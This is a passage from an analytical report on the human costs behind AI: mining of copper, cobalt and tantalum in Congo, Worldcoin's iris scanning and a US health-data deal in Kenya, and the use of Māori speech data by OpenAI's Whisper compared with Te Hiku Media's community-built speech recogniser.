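Copper conducts electricity and heat well, so it is used in cables, circuit boards, cooling plates and the wiring inside chips. Tantalum goes into capacitors, small components that keep the voltage steady, and into thin layers that stop copper from seeping into silicon. Cobalt is in some of the lithium-ion batteries that keep a data centre running when the power fails.

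A standard server weighs 15.8 kilograms and contains about a kilogram of copper and 0.3 grams of tantalum, according to *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025). It also contains some tin, tungsten and gold. Congo mines all five metals. AI servers need more copper because they draw higher currents and are harder to cool, but manufacturers do not publish lists of materials. Refiners mix metal from many countries, so nobody can say how much of a given server comes from Congo.

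### AI's share of demand

The best estimates are for copper. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to need 512,000 tonnes in 2030, or about 2 percent of what the world used in 2024, according to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) projects 1.1 million tonnes, around 4 percent.

The gap depends largely on how much copper each megawatt of capacity requires, which *Photons = Tokens* puts at 27 to 66 tonnes. Schön and colleagues quote a McKinsey forecast that data centre capacity will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, or by 16 to 23 gigawatts a year. That growth would need roughly 430,000 to 610,000 tonnes of copper a year at 27 tonnes per megawatt, which is close to the IEA's figure, and 1.0 to 1.5 million at 66 tonnes. McKinsey also expects AI to take up about 70 percent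 of capacity by 2030, which puts AI's share of copper demand between 1 and 3 percent.

The IEA's figures for data centres cover copper, silicon, rare earths and gallium, but not cobalt, so a rough calculation has to do. Suppose companies add 20 gigawatts a year, install ten minutes of battery backup for all of it, and use only batteries with 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour:

$$20{,}000{,}000 \text{ kW} \times \tfrac{1}{6} \text{ h} \times 0.2 \text{ kg/kWh} \approx 670{,}000 \text{ kg}$$

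That is 670 tonnes. The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) puts world demand in 2025 at 276,000 tonnes, so backup batteries would account for about 0.24 percent of it. The true share is probably lower, because many data centres use lead-acid or lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt.

Tantalum is the hardest to estimate. Manufacturers ship roughly 12 million servers a year. At 0.3 grams of tantalum each, these servers contain 3.6 tonnes, or under 0.2 percent of the about 2,000 tonnes mined worldwide each year. If every server contained ten times as much, the share would still be below 2 percent. Neither figure includes the tantalum in the chips or what the factories waste.

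| Mineral | Congo's place in supply | Main uses | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Second-largest producer | Power grids, buildings, vehicles, electronics | AI: about 1–3% in 2030 |
| Cobalt | 73% of mined supply | Electric-car batteries 43%, portable devices 30% | Backup batteries: probably under 0.3% |
| Tantalum | A leading producer | Capacitors in all electronics, jet-engine alloys | No good estimate; servers probably under 2% |

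Most cobalt goes into cars and phones, according to EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington. If AI companies stopped buying it, the mines would lose few sales.

### Conditions at the mines

Large companies mine most of the copper and cobalt, using machines. Jobs at these mines are safer than digging by hand, but contractors employ many of the workers. In 2021 the British group RAID and a Congolese legal aid centre found that contractors supplied 57 percent of the workforce at five big mines. Many of these workers earned less than $402 a month, the researchers' estimate of a living wage in the area.

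Artisanal miners, who dig with hand tools, supply the rest. Older estimates put their share of Congo's cobalt at 10 to 30 percent, and that share falls when prices fall. A photograph in AFP's *US targets Africa's critical minerals to counter rivals* (2026) shows men in Kolwezi passing bags of copper ore along a human chain in a shaft 110 metres deep, though Congolese rules limit artisanal pits to 30 metres. In November 2025 at least 32 people died when a makeshift bridge collapsed at the Kalando mine. The government's artisanal mining agency reported that soldiers' gunfire had caused a panic.

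No one has a reliable count of the children who work in these mines. The usual figure of 40,000 comes from a 2014 UNICEF estimate and covers all mining in southern Katanga. When Amnesty International interviewed children there for a 2016 report, most said they earned one or two dollars a day. In a 2025 survey of over 1,400 artisanal cobalt miners, the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab classified about 9 percent as child labourers and more than a third as being in forced labour. The forced-labour figure depends on how the researchers classified people who work because they have no other income. The same problem makes it hard to say how far workers in Nairobi chose their jobs.

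Industrial mines cause most of the displacement. In 2023 Amnesty International and a Congolese partner described forced evictions around Kolwezi as companies expanded their pits onto land where people lived and farmed. At one site, residents said soldiers had burned down their settlement in 2016 to clear land for Chemaf, a copper and cobalt company. Chemaf denied responsibility.

Armed groups are a problem mainly in the east, where people dig coltan, the ore of tantalum. In 2024 M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, captured Rubaya, which produces around 15 percent of the world's tantalum. United Nations experts estimated that the group was collecting about $800,000 a month from the coltan trade. AFP reported that the conflict was continuing in late November 2026.

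The worst abuses occur in mining coltan and hand-dug cobalt, which AI uses in very small amounts, while most of the copper comes from industrial mines. Defenders of the industry can fairly say that AI did not create these conditions and could not end them by buying less. But a company's small share of demand does not reduce its responsibility for the metal it buys. A firm that uses a thousandth of the world's cobalt can still ask where it came from, and companies as rich as Google and Microsoft can afford to find out.

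### Who gains between the mine and the chip

An artisanal miner sells sacks of ore to a local trader, who sets the price after judging the weight and quality. Miners often complain that traders cheat them on both. Industrial companies keep what remains after paying wages, taxes, royalties and, where Gécamines is a partner, its share. Since 2018 Congo has charged royalties of 3.5 percent on copper and 10 percent on cobalt and coltan. Minerals provide nearly all of the country's exports and much of the government's revenue, so the claim that mining pays for public services has some merit, though corruption takes a portion.

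Most Congolese copper leaves the country as nearly pure metal. Cobalt leaves mainly as hydroxide, a half-processed powder that Chinese companies then refine. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of supply-chain chokepoints, puts China's share of cobalt refining at 79 percent. Component makers, mostly in Asia, turn the metals into capacitors, boards and batteries. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in California designs most of those used for AI. In recent years Nvidia has kept more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs.

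At about $6 a pound, the kilogram of copper in a standard server is worth $13, and Congo's royalty on it is 46 cents. A server with eight of Nvidia's best chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. As with pay in Nairobi, the ratio doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because most of the value comes from engineering done elsewhere. Congo could not capture much of that value by charging more for copper, but it could realistically gain from refining its own cobalt. In June 2026 the government banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates to encourage local processing (Reuters, *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says*, 2026). The order changes little for cobalt, since cobalt hydroxide is already processed beyond the concentrate stage. Refining also needs reliable electricity, and the money for Congo's next big dam, Inga 3, is not yet in place.

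### Congo's limits on cobalt exports

An independent government can also raise the price by selling less, and it can take export rights back from foreign companies. Leopold's subjects had no government that could do either. Congo stopped all cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October. The limit for 2026 and 2027 is 96,600 tonnes a year, according to the US Geological Survey. Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026) reports that the regulator took back rights that companies had not used by the end of June and gave them to a state-controlled entity.

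Congo's limits on cobalt exports have had mixed results. MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) reports that the price of cobalt hydroxide more than quadrupled, then fell by almost half from its April peak. Congo exported 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, against more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. To earn as much from the smaller amount, it needed a price about 2.4 times as high. The peak price was well above that level. By November, the price was probably close to it, if the rise is measured from just before the first ban.

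On 30 November Congo suspended exports again, with a review due after four months. A country with most of the supply can push up the price for a while, but its customers adapt. Indonesia raised its cobalt output by 29 percent in 2025, the Cobalt Institute reports, and carmakers are switching to batteries without cobalt. The suspension also harms some people in Congo more than others. Associated Press' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026) reports that it covers artisanal production. A large company can store its cobalt and keep selling copper, but a family that lives on what it digs each day cannot wait four months for a review.

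### The agreement with the United States

Congo signed a minerals agreement with the United States on 4 December 2025, hoping for investment and diplomatic help against the M23. Under the *Strategic Partnership Agreement*, Congo lists mines and unexplored areas that American investors can bid on first. They have three months to submit a proposal and up to six more to negotiate before anyone else can bid. Bidding then opens to a second group, which excludes companies with substantial ownership from China or other countries that American law treats as adversaries.

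Public Citizen, an American consumer group, calls the list "essentially a shopping list" for US companies. That fairly describes its purpose, but Congo chooses what goes on the list and which proposal to accept, and may sign partnerships with other countries. The agreement also recognises Congo's sovereign right to set its export policy. Congo must notify Washington of changes to cobalt quotas, but the suspension of November 2026 suggests that this requirement has not constrained its decisions.

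The tax terms restrict Congo more. It promised to change its law within a year to offer a renewable ten-year guarantee against tax changes. Mining investors often ask for such guarantees because a mine takes years to pay for itself. But a government that grants one gives up much of its control over taxes on those projects, and defenders cite that control as proof of its independence. The obligations are also lopsided, because Congo must amend its laws while the text commits neither side to spending money. Either country can withdraw, but only after five years' notice.

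Congo passed the tax law in August 2026. The most tangible result for the United States so far is a trial shipment of 12,000 tonnes of copper to its mineral reserve, according to allAfrica's *Un an après l'accord stratégique avec les États-Unis* (2026). That is well under 1 percent of Congo's yearly output. The statement from the two governments' November meeting included no figures for money invested in Congo or jobs created. AFP reports that an American company and an Indian partner have announced the purchase of Chemaf, and that an American-backed group is negotiating for 40 percent of two Glencore mines. These deals would change who owns the mines, but would not in themselves add new mines or increase metal processing in Congo.

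The agreement may also affect who governs the country. Neema (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warns that President Félix Tshisekedi is drawing Washington into his pursuit of a third term, although the constitution allows only two. If Neema is right, the agreement could make it harder for voters to hold the president to account for how he uses the country's minerals.

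### The five tests

Villagers in the rubber concessions risked their lives if they refused to work. Most miners today can quit, though their alternatives are usually worse. Families whose homes are in the way of a pit often cannot refuse, and neither can people living under the M23 at Rubaya.

Companies pay for the ore they buy, but evicting people without proper compensation is taking, and so is a levy that rebels enforce with guns. Most of the final gain goes to refiners, chip companies and AI firms abroad. Congo still receives wages, royalties and taxes, and its copper industry does much of the processing locally, as Java's sugar factories did. Cobalt brings Congo less lasting benefit, and mining it leaves pollution and abandoned pits.

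The state has power to change the terms, but miners have very little. Former child miners and relatives of children killed in the mines sued Apple, Dell, Microsoft, Tesla and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 2024. The judges held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with the people who had exploited the children. Kenyan moderators can at least argue that Meta controlled their work, whereas Congolese cobalt passes through several traders, refiners and manufacturers before it reaches a data centre.

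Industrial copper mining is partly extractive, but it does not operate colonially, because Congo can tax, restrict and renegotiate it. Hand-dug cobalt is more clearly extractive, though AI accounts for very little of it. The coltan trade at Rubaya comes closest to colonial extraction, because the M23 and its Rwandan backers, armed rulers whom nobody elected, profit from other people's digging. An AI company becomes involved when it buys hardware without checking where the tantalum came from.

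## Kenya: iris scans and health records

In Kenya, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, dealt directly with the people whose data it collected, whereas miners at Rubaya never deal directly with an AI company. It photographed the eyes of hundreds of thousands of people and paid them in cryptocurrency until the government stopped it. In December 2025, the United States offered Kenya health aid on condition that it share data from its medical systems. Data in general fits the colonial pattern badly, but the comparison is harder to dismiss in these two cases because people do not post their irises or HIV diagnoses online and cannot change them if someone misuses them.

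### What the Orb records

Worldcoin, which renamed itself World in 2024, wants to give everyone a digital identity that proves they are human and have registered only once. Its camera, a metal sphere called the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises. Software then converts the iris pattern into a string of ones and zeros called an iris code, and the system compares the new code *a* with every code *b* it already holds:

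$$d(a,b) = \frac{\text{positions where } a \text{ and } b \text{ differ}}{\text{positions compared}}$$

Iris codes from different eyes differ in about half their positions, while codes from the same eye differ in far fewer. If the fraction of positions that differ between two codes falls below a set threshold, the system treats the person as already registered.

Mistakes become more likely as the database grows. If two different people match by accident with probability *f*, and *N* people have registered, the system wrongly turns away a newcomer with probability:

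$$1-(1-f)^N$$

With a million people registered and *f* at one in a million, that chance is 63 percent. Keeping it below 1 percent with eight billion people registered requires an *f* of around one in a trillion. The company therefore needed very accurate software, which it trained on pictures of its users. During its early trials, it said it was storing more data than it eventually would, and that it would delete the biometric data once it had trained its algorithms. According to the company, the Orb deleted the photographs by default after the official launch in July 2023, but users could agree to let the company keep them for training.

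### 7,000 shillings for a scan

*Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, dates the first scans in Kenya to May 2021. People who registered received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly $50. That was more than half of what the control group in the Sama trial earned in a month in 2020. CIPIT says over 350,000 Kenyans registered, while *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) puts the number at around 300,000.

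In August 2023, the government suspended the project days after its launch drew long queues in Nairobi. A court also ordered the project to stop processing new biometric data, as JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported. The police closed a criminal investigation in 2024 without bringing charges, but a civil case by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, continued.

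The group won on 5 May 2025. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya found that the companies had begun scanning people without registering as the law required and without properly assessing the risks. In June 2022 the data protection regulator had told them to restrict their processing, and they had replied that they would carry on. The judge also held that users had not given valid consent, because the companies had tied the scan to a payment and disclosed too little, and Orb operators often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. The companies, like the Spanish with the Requerimiento, treated people as having agreed to words they had often never read.

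The court banned further collection and gave the companies seven days to delete the data they had obtained by these means, under the regulator's supervision. According to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' biometric data after court ruling*, the regulator has since said that the company erased all the scans from its 2023 enrolment. The Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion. But the regulator's confirmation does not cover the scans from 2021 and 2022, and the court's order does not cover software the company had already trained on the biometric data. Regulators can go further, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete both users' pictures and the facial recognition models it had built from them.

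### The health agreement

In an agreement signed with Kenya on 4 December 2025, the United States promised up to $1.6 billion over five years, mainly to treat and prevent HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) reports that the aid depended on Kenya transferring data.

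Kenya did not accept everything the United States first asked for. The journalist Emily Bass published the terms of the American template in *US Demands Log-In Credentials for Other Countries' Health Data Systems*. People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* (2025) describes the version Kenya signed, and Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya refused a separate agreement on sharing specimens.

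| Term | American template | What Kenya signed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of data sharing | 25 years | 7 years |
| Governing law | American | Kenyan law prevails in a conflict |
| If the arrangement breaks down | US keeps access for ten years | Kenya may restrict access if US funding falls |
| Pathogen specimens | Separate sharing agreement | None signed |

The United States would receive aggregated data, such as the number of patients on a treatment. It would also receive login credentials for some systems "where appropriate". Kenya would withhold individuals' records "to the maximum extent practical", which allows exceptions. Kenya kept ownership of the data, but the two governments left any sharing of benefits to later agreements.

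Legal experts disagree about how well this protected patients. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, say the agreement prohibits any use beyond its stated purposes, but that Kenya may have no way to check compliance. Munga and Mosero say it contains no binding restrictions on secondary use, and are especially worried about genetic data from pathogens. The text does limit use to the agreed health programmes, so Maleche and colleagues' reading seems more accurate. But the difference matters little in practice if Kenya can't see how the United States uses its copy of the data.

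Aggregation does not fully protect people either. If a village clinic reports 41 HIV patients in March and 42 in April, a neighbour who knows that only one new person came in April has learned that person's diagnosis. In *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (JURIST, 2026), the legal scholar Shirley Genga warns that AI makes such inferences easier and says the agreement does not mention AI.

### The court cases

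A consumer federation and a senator, Okiya Omtatah, sued the Kenyan government, and the High Court suspended the agreement within weeks. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal let it go ahead. The appeal judges later explained that patients could die if treatment stopped, according to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026). The government had told them that the programmes served about 1.4 million Kenyans.

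On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared both the health agreement and the data-sharing agreement void. ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports that the court refused the government's request for a 30-day delay. KELIN Kenya's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), from a legal group whose director co-wrote the article by Maleche and colleagues, says the way the government made the agreements breached constitutional rules on public participation, transparency and accountability. On that reasoning, the government could consult the public and then sign much the same terms.

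The agreement had been in force for almost seven months by then. Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026) reports that the consumer federation had argued that no Kenyan court could recall data once Kenya had shared it. A ruling can end American access without, by itself, retrieving copies of data already shared.

### What other African governments did

Most governments that received a similar offer signed an agreement. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 36 countries that had signed by October 2026, 25 of them in Africa. Ghana and Zimbabwe are not on the list.

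Ghana refused in April 2026. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) quotes its data protection chief as saying that ten American entities would have had access to its health data systems without needing approval each time. The article was written for China's state news agency, which has its own reasons to publicise such complaints. Zimbabwe turned down $365 million. A government spokesman, Nick Mangwana, said that Zimbabwe would supply "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no guarantee of getting the resulting medicines, and that the United States offered no data in return. The American embassy denied seeking anyone's private data, and said that Zimbabweans had received American treatments and vaccines for decades (allAfrica, *U.S. Disputes Zimbabwean Govt's Recent Account On $365 Million Health Deal*, 2026). Health GAP, a campaign group, warned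 in September 2026 that the standoff could lead to the collapse of Zimbabwe's health services.

Zambia held out and got better terms. You and colleagues report that it shelved the deal in May after Washington demanded that it sign a minerals agreement at the same time, although Zambia's health minister said he never saw such a link in writing. Zimba (2026) reports in *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* that in October the two governments removed the clauses on patient data and specimens, and the United States still promised $1.52 billion. This suggests the data was less essential to the aid than the American offer implied, though Zambian officials had talked of a larger deal days earlier.

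### Is anyone training AI on the records?

No published evidence shows that anyone has used Kenyan health records obtained under the agreement to train AI. *African Business* says the Trump administration increasingly ties aid to data that American technology companies can use for training, but its only support is the president's general promises to lead the world in AI. Munga and Mosero mention that the agreement might allow training. Aggregated data would also be of limited use. A table of how many people collected HIV drugs in each county might help a model forecast demand for medicines, but it could not train one to read X-rays. Individual records and pathogen genomes would be much more valuable.

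The iris scans have a documented connection to AI, while the health records have only a possible one. Governments elsewhere in Africa paid less attention to the scans than to the records.

### Paragraph 178 of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Paragraph 178 of Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical has become the best-known statement of this worry. It calls health data, genetic maps and demographic information the new "rare earths" of power, and warns that the digital age could become "colonial in another form". Fides News Agency's *"Magnifica humanitas" and the risk of the digital age* quotes much of the paragraph, which does not name Kenya.

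It makes several factual claims. It says that outsiders now extract health data from fragile regions, often "under the pretext of aid, research or innovation", and can use it to train predictive models and guide investment. It also says that whoever controls a people's health data gains lasting leverage and can influence who gets medicines.

Data can train models, but that does not show that anyone has used it that way. The word "pretext" requires evidence about motives, and it fits Kenya poorly because the American money was meant to buy drugs and pay health workers. The claim about leverage gets the order wrong in Kenya's case, since Washington could ask for the data because it already paid for the medicines. Data might add to that power later, for example if a company knew more about a country's future need for a drug than the country's health ministry did.

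The moral claims are that shared knowledge should be a common good, and that people should decide who uses data about them and for whose benefit. Someone can accept both without believing that any extraction has taken place. But a health ministry could not track an outbreak properly if clinics needed everyone's consent before counting them. Public oversight of how governments use such statistics is a more workable form of control, and the Kenyan court enforced something like it.

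### The kipande

Colonial Kenya had its own biometric database. The kipande, a pass that tied African men to their employers, carried their fingerprints. A 1915 law required men to carry it from about the age of sixteen, though officials began to enforce the law only after the First World War. Many men wore the pass around the neck in a metal case. Each employer entered the man's wages, so the next employer could see how little he could offer. A man could not legally work for anyone else until his employer had signed him off, and the police used a copy in Nairobi to help find men who had deserted.

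Africans protested against it from the start. In March 1922 the government arrested Harry Thuku, a leader of the protests, and police fired on a crowd demanding his release, killing at least 21 people. In the late 1940s the colony planned a card with fingerprints for people of all races. European settlers objected to giving their fingerprints, and officials agreed that literate people could provide a photograph and signature instead.

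World's iris scans, like the kipande, relied on checking a bodily mark against a central register, but nobody in Kenya needed a World ID to work or walk down a street. The comparison would be stronger if employers or essential websites began to require one.

The kipande's fingerprints were dangerous because the people who held them wanted to control the men who had given them, and health records carry a similar risk. Kenyan law punishes sex between men, and HIV programmes collect information about men who have sex with men. Police could use records that identify these patients to prosecute them, which they could not do with only a count of patients. Maleche and colleagues want a firewall between health data and the police or immigration authorities, because people who fear exposure may stop seeking treatment.

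### Consent when people are poor

The simplest defence of World is that adults chose to trade a scan for money. Many of them needed the 7,000 shillings. A rule against paying poor people for data would have denied them that money in order to protect them from a risk they might have thought worth taking.

Critics can answer that the money was too tempting for the choice to count. Research ethicists call this undue inducement, meaning a payment that leads people to ignore risks they would otherwise care about. The evidence for it is fairly weak. In 2021 Scott Halpern and colleagues published two randomised trials that offered American patients up to $500 to join real medical studies. They found no sign that larger payments made people less sensitive to risk, or worked mainly on the poor. Kenyans queuing for an Orb were much poorer than most of those patients, so the result may not carry over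 fully. But it suggests that needing money is a different problem from misunderstanding a deal.

The consent World collected was invalid mainly because people did not know what they were agreeing to. When an operator accepts the terms on someone's behalf, the agreement is invalid whether that person is rich or poor. The case against the company would be much weaker if it had explained the scan clearly, offered the same money and let people withdraw. Critics could still ask whether the payment was fair, as they could for the labellers in Nairobi.

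Governments also bargain under pressure. An opinion article in Devex argues that Kenya accepted the health agreement out of desperation, after the United States had suspended its aid in early 2025 and HIV programmes had stalled. This is closer to the colonial hut tax than anything World did, because the party making the offer had first made the alternative worse. In *Kenya's High Court Suspends US Health Deal* (Cullinan, 2025), Peter Maybarduk of Public Citizen says the new deals offered less support than Trump had taken away that year. An American official could reply that stopping a gift is not like taxing someone's hut, and that no country owes another aid for ever. That is a good reply to a charge of theft, but a weaker one when a donor has encouraged a country to build its HIV treatment around the donor's money and then stops with almost no warning.

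### Copying data and taking land

Copying health data, like copying books to train AI, leaves the owner with the original. Economists call such goods non-rival, and this is the strongest reason to think the term "data colonialism" exaggerates.

Countries also have reasons to share health data. Early data about an outbreak can help several countries at once, and donors need to know whether medicines reach patients. In 2025 the United States withdrew $50 million a year in aid from Zambia over what it called "systemic theft" of donated supplies. Medical AI models trained mostly on data from patients elsewhere may also make mistakes with African patients. The German development agency GIZ estimates that only 2 percent of AI training data comes from Africa, *African Business* reports.

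Copying data can still deprive a patient of privacy. It can also weaken a government's bargaining power, because a buyer who already has a copy has no reason to pay for another. Taking data usually does less damage at first than taking land, but it is harder to undo. Kenya bought back many settler farms after independence, whereas nobody can prove that every copy of an iris code has been deleted.

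Countries have used the threat of withholding data to get something in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Four years later the organisation's members agreed that companies using shared flu viruses should provide vaccines or other benefits in return. Alberto Lemma of ODI Global, a London think tank, told *African Business* that African states should bargain together in a similar way, asking for access to AI tools, lower prices and research partnerships. But withholding samples is risky, because a virus can spread while governments negotiate.

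### The five tests

Kenyans could walk past an Orb, but many who stopped knew too little to make an informed choice. Patients had no practical way to keep their data out of the health statistics. Their governments could refuse for them, and Ghana and Zimbabwe did, though patients there may suffer as a result.

World paid for the scans but took them without valid consent, and its investors and staff reserved a quarter of all the tokens for themselves. Kenya gained little from it except a useful precedent. The health agreement would have brought Kenya far more than anyone has shown the data to be worth, and the lasting benefits would have included drugs and laboratory staff.

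Redress worked unusually well in both cases. People whom World had never scanned could sue on behalf of those it had, and the court rejected the companies' objection that they had not been served papers abroad. World's collection was extractive, but a Kenyan judge could stop it. No one could do the same for the men who wore the kipande. On present evidence, the health agreement was not extractive. However, the 25-year template applied American law and let access continue after the deal ended, which would have left a Kenyan court with very little to enforce.

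## New Zealand: Māori speech data and AI built by communities

OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser, on Māori speech it copied from the web. Unlike World's operators, who met the Kenyans whose eyes they scanned, OpenAI never met the speakers. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, objects to this. It had already built its own recogniser from speech that people recorded for that purpose, so we can compare two ways of making the same tool.

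### How the language declined

Britain annexed New Zealand in 1840, after signing the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs. From 1847 the colonial government subsidised mission schools on condition that they taught in English, and the Native Schools Act of 1867 extended the English requirement to state schools in Māori villages. Teachers often punished children, sometimes by beating them, for speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language.

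According to Hickey (2022), 90 percent of Māori schoolchildren spoke te reo in 1913, but only 12 percent of all Māori did in 1985. Schools do not seem to have destroyed the language by themselves, since nearly all the children still spoke it 46 years after the Act. The steepest fall came after the Second World War, when most Māori families moved to towns where people spoke English. Many parents who had been punished for speaking te reo at school then raised their children in English.

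*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku, counts about 71,000 highly proficient speakers of te reo Māori in 2024 and 190,000 people who can hold a conversation in it. Many of them learned it as a second language. Most speakers born before about 1930 grew up without English at home, so recordings of them preserve sounds and expressions that learners rarely hear elsewhere.

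### Ten days of recording

Te Hiku belongs to five iwi, or tribes, and has existed since 1990, according to RNZ, the public radio broadcaster. It has interviewed elders on air for decades. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* puts Te Hiku's archive at around 1,000 hours of te reo Māori, while the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, mentions 3,500 hours of speech by native speakers.

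Either amount is too much to transcribe by hand. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (Wong, Wong She and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of linguists which found that an hour of speech can take up to 40 hours to transcribe. At that rate, 1,000 hours would take one person about 20 years of full-time work.

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with exact transcripts, and few existed in te reo Māori. Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian technologist at Te Hiku, first visited gatherings of elders to explain how such a model works and ask for their agreement, as *Gramsci's Nightmare* (2025) recounts. Te Hiku then asked the public to read phrases aloud. According to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, for a total of more than 300 hours,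 or about seven minutes each.

Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech, using free software from Mozilla. It later used an NVIDIA toolkit to train a new model from scratch for te reo and New Zealand English. That model has 120 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 1,550 million in the largest versions of Whisper.

Researchers usually measure such systems by their word error rate:

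$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S* is the number of words the system gets wrong, *D* the number it leaves out, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number the speaker said. Te Hiku reduced its error rate from 27 to 10 percent on its own 37-speaker test. Lee reports 92 percent accuracy for te reo. Accuracy is 82 percent for speech that mixes te reo and English, according to Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), a reprint of an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

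*Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists $15 million in funding for the work, presumably in New Zealand dollars, which would be roughly US$9 million. The money also paid for other tools, including a synthetic voice and a system that corrects learners' pronunciation. Much of it came from the state, which agreed in 2019 to fund Te Hiku's language project, Papa Reo, for seven years from 2020. Te Hiku's work is the best-known example of community AI, and it depends on this grant, which is about to run out.

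### The guardianship licence

Te Hiku shares its tools under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, which Te Hiku looks after for the community. The Spinoff reports that the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Mahelona advises communities not to store their recordings on free platforms such as YouTube.

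According to Timnit Gebru's *Frugal AI* (2026), Te Hiku kept this control by turning down money from an American company that wanted to license its data, because its work has to serve Māori first. Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute in 2020, runs an independent research institute that works with small language organisations.

At the University of Waikato, computer scientist Te Taka Keegan faced a similar choice over a synthetic Māori voice. His team built it from less than eight hours of recordings of a single speaker, and it has an error rate of 6.78 percent. He has not released it publicly and is discussing with the speaker's three iwi how they might become its guardians. A Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing power, so someone will soon have to pay for both.

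A licence of this kind binds only those who accept it. A company that copies recordings from a website may never see the terms, and Te Hiku would have to discover the copying before it could complain. Guardianship also makes results harder to check, because Te Hiku does not release its test recordings and outsiders therefore cannot confirm the 10 percent figure. The test also favours the dialect of the far north, as Duncan and colleagues acknowledge, so speakers from other regions might get worse results.

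### The objection to Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 and let anyone download it. It had trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). Te Hiku responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, a post by Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023). In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they ask where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build a model from the data and release it. OpenAI has never published a list of the recordings.

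The figure of 1,381 hours may be too high. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), reports that most of its supposedly Welsh translation data was English that software had mislabelled. The same could have happened with te reo. When Wong and colleagues played Whisper a New Zealand interview that was mostly in English, six of the eight versions they tested identified the language as Māori. The opening may have contained some Māori words, but training on New Zealand English mislabelled as te reo could also explain the result. If so, OpenAI took less Māori speech than its critics think and did not know what it had taken.

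Hao (2026), in *Data Rich*, quotes Mahelona and Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, as saying that outsiders took Māori land and tried to sell it back, and are now doing the same with data "as a service". Comparing data to land exaggerates the loss, because Te Hiku still has its archive. The complaint about selling the language back is stronger. The state made fluent speech scarce by punishing children for speaking te reo, and that scarcity is part of what makes a Māori speech tool worth paying for. OpenAI did not cause the scarcity, but it could benefit from it.

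Te Hiku also worries that poor tools will damage the language. Duncan and colleagues examined FLEURS, a set of recorded sentences that companies use to test speech systems in about 100 languages. The Māori part had four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly. Its translator described heavy traffic with *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. Such mistakes can spread because learners have few fluent speakers to correct them. According to a University of Waikato report, some of the text available for building a Māori language model came from Google Translate, so new models may learn its errors. Nobody seems to have measured whether these problems change how people speak.

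### Comparing the error rates

The published figures favour Te Hiku, but they come from different tests.

| System | What it transcribed | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku, 2024 | Te reo and New Zealand English, its own test | 10% |
| Whisper large-v2, 2022 | Te reo, FLEURS | 38.5% |
| Whisper large-v2, 2022 | English, FLEURS | 4.2% |
| Whisper large-v3, best setting | Mostly English interview with Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo | 12.1% |

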